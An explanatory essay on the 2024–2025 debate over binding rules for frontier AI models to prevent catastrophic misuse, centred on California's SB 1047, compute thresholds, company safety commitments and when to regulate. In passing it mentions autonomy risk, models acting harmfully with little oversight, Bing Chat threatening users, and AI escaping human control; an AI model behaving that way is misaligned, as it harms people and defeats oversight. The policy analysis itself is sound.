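# Strict AI regulation by the end of 2025: the arguments for and against it as a response to catastrophic misuse

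## Where the deadline came from and what was being proposed

In late 2024 some AI developers, researchers and campaigners argued that governments had to put binding rules on the most capable AI models by about the end of 2025. They expected these models would soon be able to help people carry out biological attacks or very large cyberattacks. Other developers, investors and politicians replied that such rules would come too early, target the wrong thing, or hurt open-source software and competition. California's legislature had just passed a bill of roughly this kind, SB 1047, and the governor had vetoed it. Over the following year, much of what both sides wrote argued about that bill.

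### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. In late 2024 that meant systems such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which could write software and answer graduate-level science questions. Because the most capable models keep changing, a law needs a fixed way to define which models it covers. Drafters have mostly used a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations (FLOP) above which the law applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first one, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and the European Union put another into its AI Act in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and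 risk and regulators can quantify it.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass death, or damage on the scale of a billion dollars or more. Examples include a small group making and spreading a pathogen with a model's help, or criminals using a model to bring down a power grid. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes this from autonomy risk, the danger that a model working with little supervision does harmful things that nobody asked it to do. A developer can fight misuse by filtering requests and closing accounts, but these measures help much less when the model itself is the source of the harm. Most proposals of the period dealt with both dangers, so people who agreed entirely about bioweapons could still disagree about a bill.

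Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the internet and other existing tools alone. A would-be attacker gets almost no uplift from a model that repeats a textbook page, but might get a lot from one that works out why a novice's experiment keeps failing.

Developers try to keep uplift away from attackers by training models to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Amodei said it is hard to build a model that refuses to help someone make smallpox but still helps a student in a graduate virology class. This is even harder with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama models. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not cover downloaded copies, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

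A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic has had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Under this policy, if tests show that a model would help people outside governments build weapons of mass destruction, the company must add security strong enough to keep such people from stealing the model, along with filters for a narrow set of dangerous subjects. The requirements are lighter for models below that threshold.

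### How the end of 2025 became the date

The deadline arose from Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In October, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which called on governments to act within eighteen months, or by April 2026. The company argued that action was urgent because models were improving quickly. On SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, the best score it cited had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, the best score had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic described the uplift from a frontier model as still relatively small, though growing rapidly, and did not claim that models were already dangerous.

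Amodei gave the shorter deadline in a November interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. "I really think we need to do something in 2025," he says in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said he would be worried if the year ended and governments had "still done nothing about this." He was not worried yet, "because, again, the risks aren't here yet."

The date follows fairly directly from Amodei's earlier forecasts. About a year before the interview, he had told the US Senate that serious biological risks might arrive within two to three years, which meant 2025 or 2026. In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away, which meant between August 2025 and August 2027. The end of 2025 is near the start of both ranges. A deadline that early is sensible if legislation is slow and the harm would be enormous, but it was a planning date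 and relied heavily on one company's interpretation of its own test results.

Britain separately arrived at a similar timetable. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill in 2025 that would make developers' voluntary testing agreements with the government legally binding (Makaryan, 2024, *Policy Highlights, Week of November 4, 2025*).

Amodei wanted milder rules by the deadline than the phrase "strict regulation" suggests. In the interview, he repeatedly warned his own allies that rules had to be "surgical". He argued that a badly aimed law would make companies hire lawyers and run pointless tests on harmless models, and that within months the backlash would harden into a lasting consensus against any regulation. Anthropic's October post asked that developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, with some way of checking them; that the law give developers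 a reason to make those frameworks effective; and that the law stay simple. The company preferred that Congress write it, with the states as a backstop. It thought detailed prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft, could wait until best practice had settled, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years" from August 2024, which would be after the deadline.

Others wanted much stricter regulation. Also in October 2024, campaigners published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least twenty years. The campaign group ControlAI proposed national regulators that would license frontier developers, oversee their models before, during and after development, and prohibit certain capabilities, including self-improvement. These groups worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control, and less about misuse. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set a later deadline, asking governments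 for an international agreement on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. "Strict regulation by the end of 2025" therefore combines Amodei's deadline with strict measures, many of which came from campaigners who worried about more than misuse.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 and softened it several times. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed the last large round of changes, made in August, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the threat of perjury charges. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as earlier drafts had required.

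The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, so a start-up that spent less than that adapting someone else's model had no duties under the bill. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

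Before training the model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol, in effect a safety framework with legal force. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and follow it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. After release, it had to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm, produce a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required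 the owners of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

Critical harm had four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
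- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The first two branches are mostly about misuse, and the third is about autonomy. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. Calvin explained that the drafters chose the word "ordinary" deliberately, so that harm would still count if a model pieced together obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, even though an expert could have found every paper. In effect, the drafters had written a test for uplift into the law, based on what a model adds to an amateur's abilities.

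The Attorney General was to enforce the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be roughly $10 million and $30 million. These penalties, like the audits, were to start on January 1, 2026, the day after the deadline that Amodei later named.

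The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic complained in its August letter that this let the state enforce the whole statute before any harm had occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". Calvin had described the same power as narrow, since California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Both descriptions fit the text, because the state could act early but had to persuade a judge first. No official had to approve a model before its release, and the bill's nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations and guidance.

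The bill split the industry and the Democratic Party. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it, Hinton because it was "legislation with real teeth" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Elon Musk, former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers, and more than 125 figures from the entertainment industry also supported it. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and eight members of Congress from California opposed it (CalMatters, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature". Anthropic, which news reports often list as a supporter, was more tentative. It wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

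Wiener maintained throughout that the bill only wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amended text 30–9 the next day, according to the bill's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. A month later Newsom vetoed it, objecting chiefly in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses but did not. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) described such a step as unusual.

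### A ladder of strictness

The proposals differ most in what a government can do when a developer falls short, and they can be ranked in four levels by how much power they give it.

The least strict option is a voluntary commitment. Before SB 1047 reached a vote, the leading developers had agreed with the White House and several other governments to test their models for dangerous capabilities. A company that broke such a promise risked embarrassment but no legal penalty.

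A transparency law, the next step up, requires developers to disclose their safety practices, test results or incidents and penalizes them for lying or failing to disclose, but it sets no standard that a model has to meet. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took this form. In July 2025 Wiener summed up the change from SB 1047 as "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Anthropic had itself pointed out the weakness of this approach, which is that a company can declare a very weak safety policy and still comply in full.

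Mandatory testing requires developers to check their models for dangers specified in law. A testing rule becomes strict, as the term is used here, when it also sets a level of safety that models must meet. SB 1047 did this by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The strictest proposals would give the government the power to block a release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to do this on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Newsom's veto. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria. The licensing ControlAI wanted also falls into this category. SB 1047 went part of the way, since it would have let developers make the first decision about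 a release but allowed the Attorney General to ask a judge to stop it.

Positions on how strict the rules should be changed over time. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A year later it opposed SB 1047, a weaker measure, arguing that AI safety was a matter for Congress. Anthropic's request for 2025 was somewhere between a transparency law and mandatory testing, and the company said it was not committed to any one design. A transparency law passed by the deadline would arguably have counted as Amodei's "something", but it would have given ControlAI almost none of what it wanted.

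## The case for binding rules before the end of 2025

Supporters of the deadline relied on a forecast about future models. They also thought governments had to start early because laws take so long to pass and come into force, and they doubted that companies' voluntary promises would provide enough protection in the meantime. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

### The forecast

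In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told the US Senate that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

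The extrapolation relied on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, the speed of each chip was doubling every one to two years, and training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these trends multiplied the effective computing power behind a frontier model by roughly 6 to 20 each year. Amodei concluded that lawmakers should write policy for the technology expected in two or three years.

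By October 2024 Anthropic thought events were following this forecast. It cited the SWE-bench and GPQA scores, which newer models have long since overtaken, and tests by Britain's AI Safety Institute in which several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs. Anthropic's own testers found that models could already help with many hacking tasks. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach a more serious level that year, at which an unskilled person following a model's instructions could do things that otherwise take a PhD in virology. Without safeguards, he said, the number of people able to do such destructive things would rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

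AI test scores rose even faster than most specialists expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

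It is less clear that higher scores mean more dangerous attackers. A model can know a great deal of virology without enabling a novice to grow a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a mid-2025 laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet. The forecast was right about how quickly models would improve, but that did not establish when they would become dangerous.

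### Why one careful company is not enough

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei argued that some of these dangers remain if only three out of five companies are careful. Someone planning an attack can pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. A company that spends money on safeguards therefore protects the public only from its own model, while competitors that skip them save the expense.

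OpenAI has acknowledged this pressure in its own rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

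A law could remove some of this pressure by making every company bear the same costs. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, argued for turning voluntary commitments into legal ones partly for this reason. Amodei did too, complaining that the lack of a common standard was unfair to companies that had already put in the work. Anthropic plainly had an interest in such a law. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reported that after Anthropic publicized an AI-run cyberattack in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were using such alarms to get open-source models banned. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but it does not make the argument about the weakest safeguards wrong. Bengio, a university researcher, made much the same argument.

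The need for a common standard is a good reason to prefer law to promises, but it also limits how much harm any one government's law could prevent. If two careless companies out of five are enough to cause a disaster, a law that covers only three of the five does not prevent it. California can regulate companies that do business there, but it has little power over a foreign developer whose open-weight model anyone can download. Amodei told the Senate that attackers might also steal a model or build their own.

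### How companies kept their promises

Companies made two main sets of promises. Starting in July 2023, sixteen of them agreed to eight commitments with the White House, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reporting publicly on safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory promised that before the next summit, in France in early 2025, it would publish a safety framework defining intolerable levels of risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels.

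Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept the first set of commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, which matters most for keeping a dangerous model away from attackers, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

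These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company might have good reason not to reveal how it guards its model weights. Some of the companies barely develop models of their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. So the average understates how well the companies with the most capable models did. But the White House had set up no way to monitor whether any company kept its commitments.

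The Seoul promises are easier to check, because they included a deadline for publishing a document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows that shortly after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then had published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. Six had published nothing of the kind: Mistral, Zhipu, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December, lists the same twelve. Only nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting deployment, and only eight for halting development, although every signatory had promised to do both if necessary.

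In the best-known dispute, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had broken its promise to the White House to publish a report with each major release that advanced the state of the art. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that sixty British lawmakers signed a letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, had tested the model. The company had called the March version a "preview", and nobody had settled what counted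 as deployment when Google signed its commitments. The lawmakers asked it to count a model as deployed once the public could use it.

Other companies also disclosed less than critics expected. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's first one, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

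Most of these cases were failures to publish something, or to publish it on time, and in several the company had at least a partial defense. None shows that a company released a model it knew to be dangerous. But outsiders had no reliable way to tell whether a company had skipped a test or was just late publishing a document. Anthropic complained of this when it wrote that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether any company followed its own policy. The record is strong evidence for compulsory disclosure but weaker evidence for a government safety standard, because it mostly shows that outsiders did not know how safe the models were.

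Some supporters would have wanted a law even if every company had kept its promises. Bengio argued that a democratic process, rather than whichever company is most reckless, should decide how much risk to accept from powerful open models. Amodei said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies, including his own, making such decisions.

### The timing calculation

In October 2024, Anthropic said that about a year earlier it had warned of danger within two to three years. That puts the expected arrival between late 2025 and late 2026. Counting from the Senate hearing gives a window a few months earlier, so the later dates are more favorable to anyone who wanted to wait.

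SB 1047 gives a rough idea of how long a law takes. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, as TIME reported, and its penalties and audits would have started 23 months later, in January 2026. On that schedule, a legislature that wanted enforceable rules in time for a danger arriving between October 2025 and October 2026 had to introduce its bill between November 2023 and November 2024. SB 1047 met that requirement, but Newsom vetoed it. A replacement introduced in January 2025 on the same schedule would have brought its first penalties in December 2026, just after that window closed.

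By this reckoning, the end of 2025 was a late deadline. California's legislature passed SB 1047 sixteen months before its penalties would have begun. With the same delay, a law passed on the last day of 2025 could not have penalized anyone until about the end of April 2027. A law passed by the deadline would have helped in time only if it took effect within months. That is realistic for a duty to publish documents that many companies already write, but much harder for a law that needs trained auditors, agreed tests and a new regulator.

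If lawmakers waited for clear evidence, the legislative process would take just as long but start later. At the growth rates in Amodei's testimony, the effective computing power behind the best models would grow 30- to 300-fold between a bill's introduction and its first penalties. By then, attackers would be using a newer generation of models than the one lawmakers were responding to.

Legislatures can move faster in an emergency, but supporters of early action argued that they would then legislate badly. Anthropic warned of "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would slow progress without preventing disasters. This is plausible, but Anthropic gave no example. Early laws can also be bad and hard to undo. Amodei himself feared a backlash, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that policymakers' early choices can create "enduring path dependencies". The *International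 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

A better reason not to wait for a disaster is that some decisions cannot be reversed. Bengio gave the example of an open-source model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography. Its terms of use forbade this, but the developer could no longer take the model back. A law passed after the release of a much more dangerous open-weight model could punish the developer and restrict the next release, but people would still have their copies of the model.

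### Weighing early action against its cost

A simple inequality shows how these claims fit together. A government should act early if

p × e × H > C

Here p is the chance that the danger arrives before a law written in response to it could take effect. H is the harm expected during the period without that law, e is the share of that harm an early rule would prevent, and C is the total burden of the rule, including the harm of being stuck with a bad one. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values.

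Published estimates of biological risk give some idea of H. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, valued at roughly $100 billion. If a law takes two years to bring in, H is about $200 billion.

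A lower estimate comes from the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected from 77 people. The median forecast was a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median rose to 0.7% when forecasters assumed that a future trial would find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. If each such outbreak is counted as a $1 trillion loss, the additional 0.4 percentage points amount to an expected loss of $4 billion a year, or $8 billion over two years.

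| | Higher estimate of danger | Lower estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance the danger arrives first | 50% | 10% |
| e, share of harm prevented | 25% | 10% |
| H, expected harm over two years | $200 billion | $8 billion |
| p × e × H | $25 billion | $80 million |
| C, cost of the rule | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Result | Act early | Wait |

The cost is the same in both columns. Most of it is an allowance for slower innovation and bad design, since complying with a rule like SB 1047 would probably cost a few large companies far less than $10 billion. The benefit is about 300 times larger in the first column, because the harm is 25 times larger, the chance that it arrives in time is 5 times higher, and the rule is 2.5 times more effective. People who accept different columns could therefore agree on every detail of a bill and still disagree about whether to pass it.

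Supporters said more about the danger than about how much of it the rules would prevent, though the case for a rule depends on both. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that the right measures could lower the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing nearly nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. These measures were keeping frontier models closed, protecting them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Neither SB 1047 nor Anthropic's proposal included all of them, so either would probably have achieved less.

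The inequality also treats H and C as fixed. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), losses from delay often multiply in closely connected systems, while losses from acting early often just add up. A longer delay would then raise H much faster than an earlier start raises C. This holds for something like a pandemic, where each infection leads to others. It is less convincing when a bad early rule also does more damage the longer it lasts.

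### Disclosure first, or strict rules at once

People who agreed on the deadline could still want very different laws. By late 2024 Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety frameworks and test results first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave the fullest argument for starting with disclosure. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and have little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Governments that wait for more evidence before requiring disclosure make that evidence harder to get.

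This argument is persuasive even for someone who accepts the lower estimate of danger. In that column, a rule is worth having if it costs less than $80 million, and a duty to publish might cost less than that. The threshold for a duty to publish should be lower, though, because it would directly prevent fewer attacks than a safety standard would. Its main benefit, which the inequality leaves out, is that it helps governments find out what p and H are before they decide on anything stricter.

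Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) thought disclosure was not enough. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they wrote that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if necessary. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. The strictest requirements would take effect automatically when models reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. This is a sensible answer to the timing problem, because a legislature can pass such a law early without imposing the strictest requirements until they are needed.

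Advocates of binding rules had a technical objection to relying on published test results. A test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the capability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. A company could therefore publish honest, reassuring results for a dangerous model.

This group saw SB 1047 as a compromise. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and predicted that rejecting it would look like a mistake within a year, when more capable models came out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, also wanted binding duties to test models and reduce severe risks, according to *California AI Legislation* in its sister organization's AI Safety Newsletter.

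Amodei had once been closer to this position. In 2023 he told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. But he also said in that testimony that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy. Bengio, Hinton and their coauthors doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate models well, which was one reason they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Someone would still have to judge whether a developer's proof was good enough, and in 2025 there was little agreement on how to do that.

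## The case for waiting for better evidence

Opponents of early rules argued from this lack of agreement. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, a legislature will struggle to write a good rule against it, and a bad rule may do more harm than waiting another year or two. Many opponents accepted that AI could become very dangerous but, in terms of the inequality above, expected any rule written in 2024 to prevent little of the harm and cost a lot.

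### Why early rules tend to be bad ones

The general form of the argument is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and it has become hard to steer.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei applied the dilemma to the debates of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic could already see that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons, but it was much less sure what form the risks would take, how to test for them, or how to reduce them. A law written with such limited understanding could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the worst dangers.

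Amodei's best evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework. He wrote that when the company sets itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. The 95% figure is illustrative. Still, Anthropic knew its models better than any legislator did and had good reason to write a sensible list. It could also fix its mistakes by rewriting the policy, whereas a legislature would have to amend a law.

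Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind people that they are using AI, as often as every hour. It is unclear whether the reminders would work, and people who see them constantly may start ignoring important notices. Many such laws lack adequate funding or procedures for studying their effects. They also lack sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. A useless rule can therefore stay in force for years, and people who have to follow it may turn against regulation in general. Amodei raised this concern in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview.

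These objections are good ones against a detailed list of required tests, but weaker against SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care and let them write their own protocols. What counts as reasonable care changes as researchers learn more, so legislators did not need to know in 2024 which tests would matter in 2026. But a flexible standard gives more discretion to the officials and judges who interpret it, which worried some critics.

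The dilemma does not by itself justify waiting, because a government that waits may have to act when change has become harder and more expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the early internet as an example. Researchers were already writing about poor computer security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but did not address the underlying design, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, its security flaws were very hard to remove.

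### How a narrow regulator could become a broad one

In 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, the policy writer Dean Ball described in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* how an agency with a narrow purpose might drift from it. He assumed that AI will threaten the interests of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers within ten to twenty years, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups.

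Suppose a state creates an agency to police catastrophic risks from frontier models. If people are using models to launch $500 million cyberattacks, the FBI and other agencies will step in. If they are not, the new agency has staff and a budget but little to do. Now suppose parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask legislators to look into it. The agency has no authority over education, but its staff are the state's experts on the models those parents use. They reread a developer's safety paperwork, decide that the developer has not really given "reasonable assurance" that its model is safe, demand internal records, and perhaps sue. In the next session, legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

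Ball's story is hypothetical, and the August amendments removed several details it relied on, including the agency itself and the "reasonable assurance" standard. An earlier draft had also let the agency lower the compute threshold for fine-tuned models at will, with no minimum cost. The final bill added the $10 million floor. The incentives Ball described would still affect any regulator that oversees models rather than what people do with them.

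One reader replied to *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that having no agency could be worse, because a law passed in a panic after a scandal would probably be broader than SB 1047 and subject to the same pressures. Ball's argument strongly supports writing narrow powers into a statute. It supports going without a statute only if legislators will be at least as careful later, which seems doubtful after a disaster.

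### Newsom's veto

Newsom worried more about what SB 1047 targeted than about a future agency. Because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any solution to draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

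An earlier version of the bill did cover smaller models if they were expected to perform as well as those above the compute threshold. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, political pressure had led legislators to remove that clause by the summer of 2024. Newsom's criticism was accurate for the bill he received, but it was partly a criticism of the compromises that had helped the bill pass the legislature.

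His point about use makes sense for many harms. A model that screens job applicants deserves more scrutiny than the same model writing a birthday poem. But his point applies poorly to catastrophic misuse, because attackers will not confine themselves to uses that a regulator has labeled high-risk. The danger depends mostly on what the model can do and who has access to it.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he thought California might have to act without Congress. But he did not say what evidence would be enough for him to sign a stricter bill. He pointed to work then under way, including guidance by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, on national security risks. Less than four months later, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Casper and colleagues thought the institute might close, but it survived as the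 Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A state that waits for federal evidence may find that the next administration has other priorities.

### What would count as enough evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a fuller argument for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The researchers wrote that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy, and that passing major laws without understanding the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, which is closely related to uplift and means the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. They also said that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act.

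These researchers still wanted governments to act in the meantime. They thought transparency requirements would help people analyze the risks of advanced models, and that a public registry of such models might help too. They also proposed an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of misuse after release. They expected much more powerful and risky models soon, but they did not say how strong the evidence for a strict rule had to be or who would decide.

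Casper and colleagues thought this vagueness could turn into permanent delay. They argued that companies keep evidence to themselves and that the published evidence is skewed. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them work for AI companies or have taken their money. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Companies also have a legal reason not to write down what they find, since lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a hazard may end up in court. A government that insists on proof before acting may therefore be waiting for evidence that companies avoid recording.

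Casper and colleagues compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's defense of cigarettes. By the 1950s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research while publicly stressing how uncertain it was, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the pack. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to technology companies that their article did not disclose. The article was later updated to note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the affiliations themselves were not identified.

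Companies can also influence regulators without hiding anything. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US rules, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex information.

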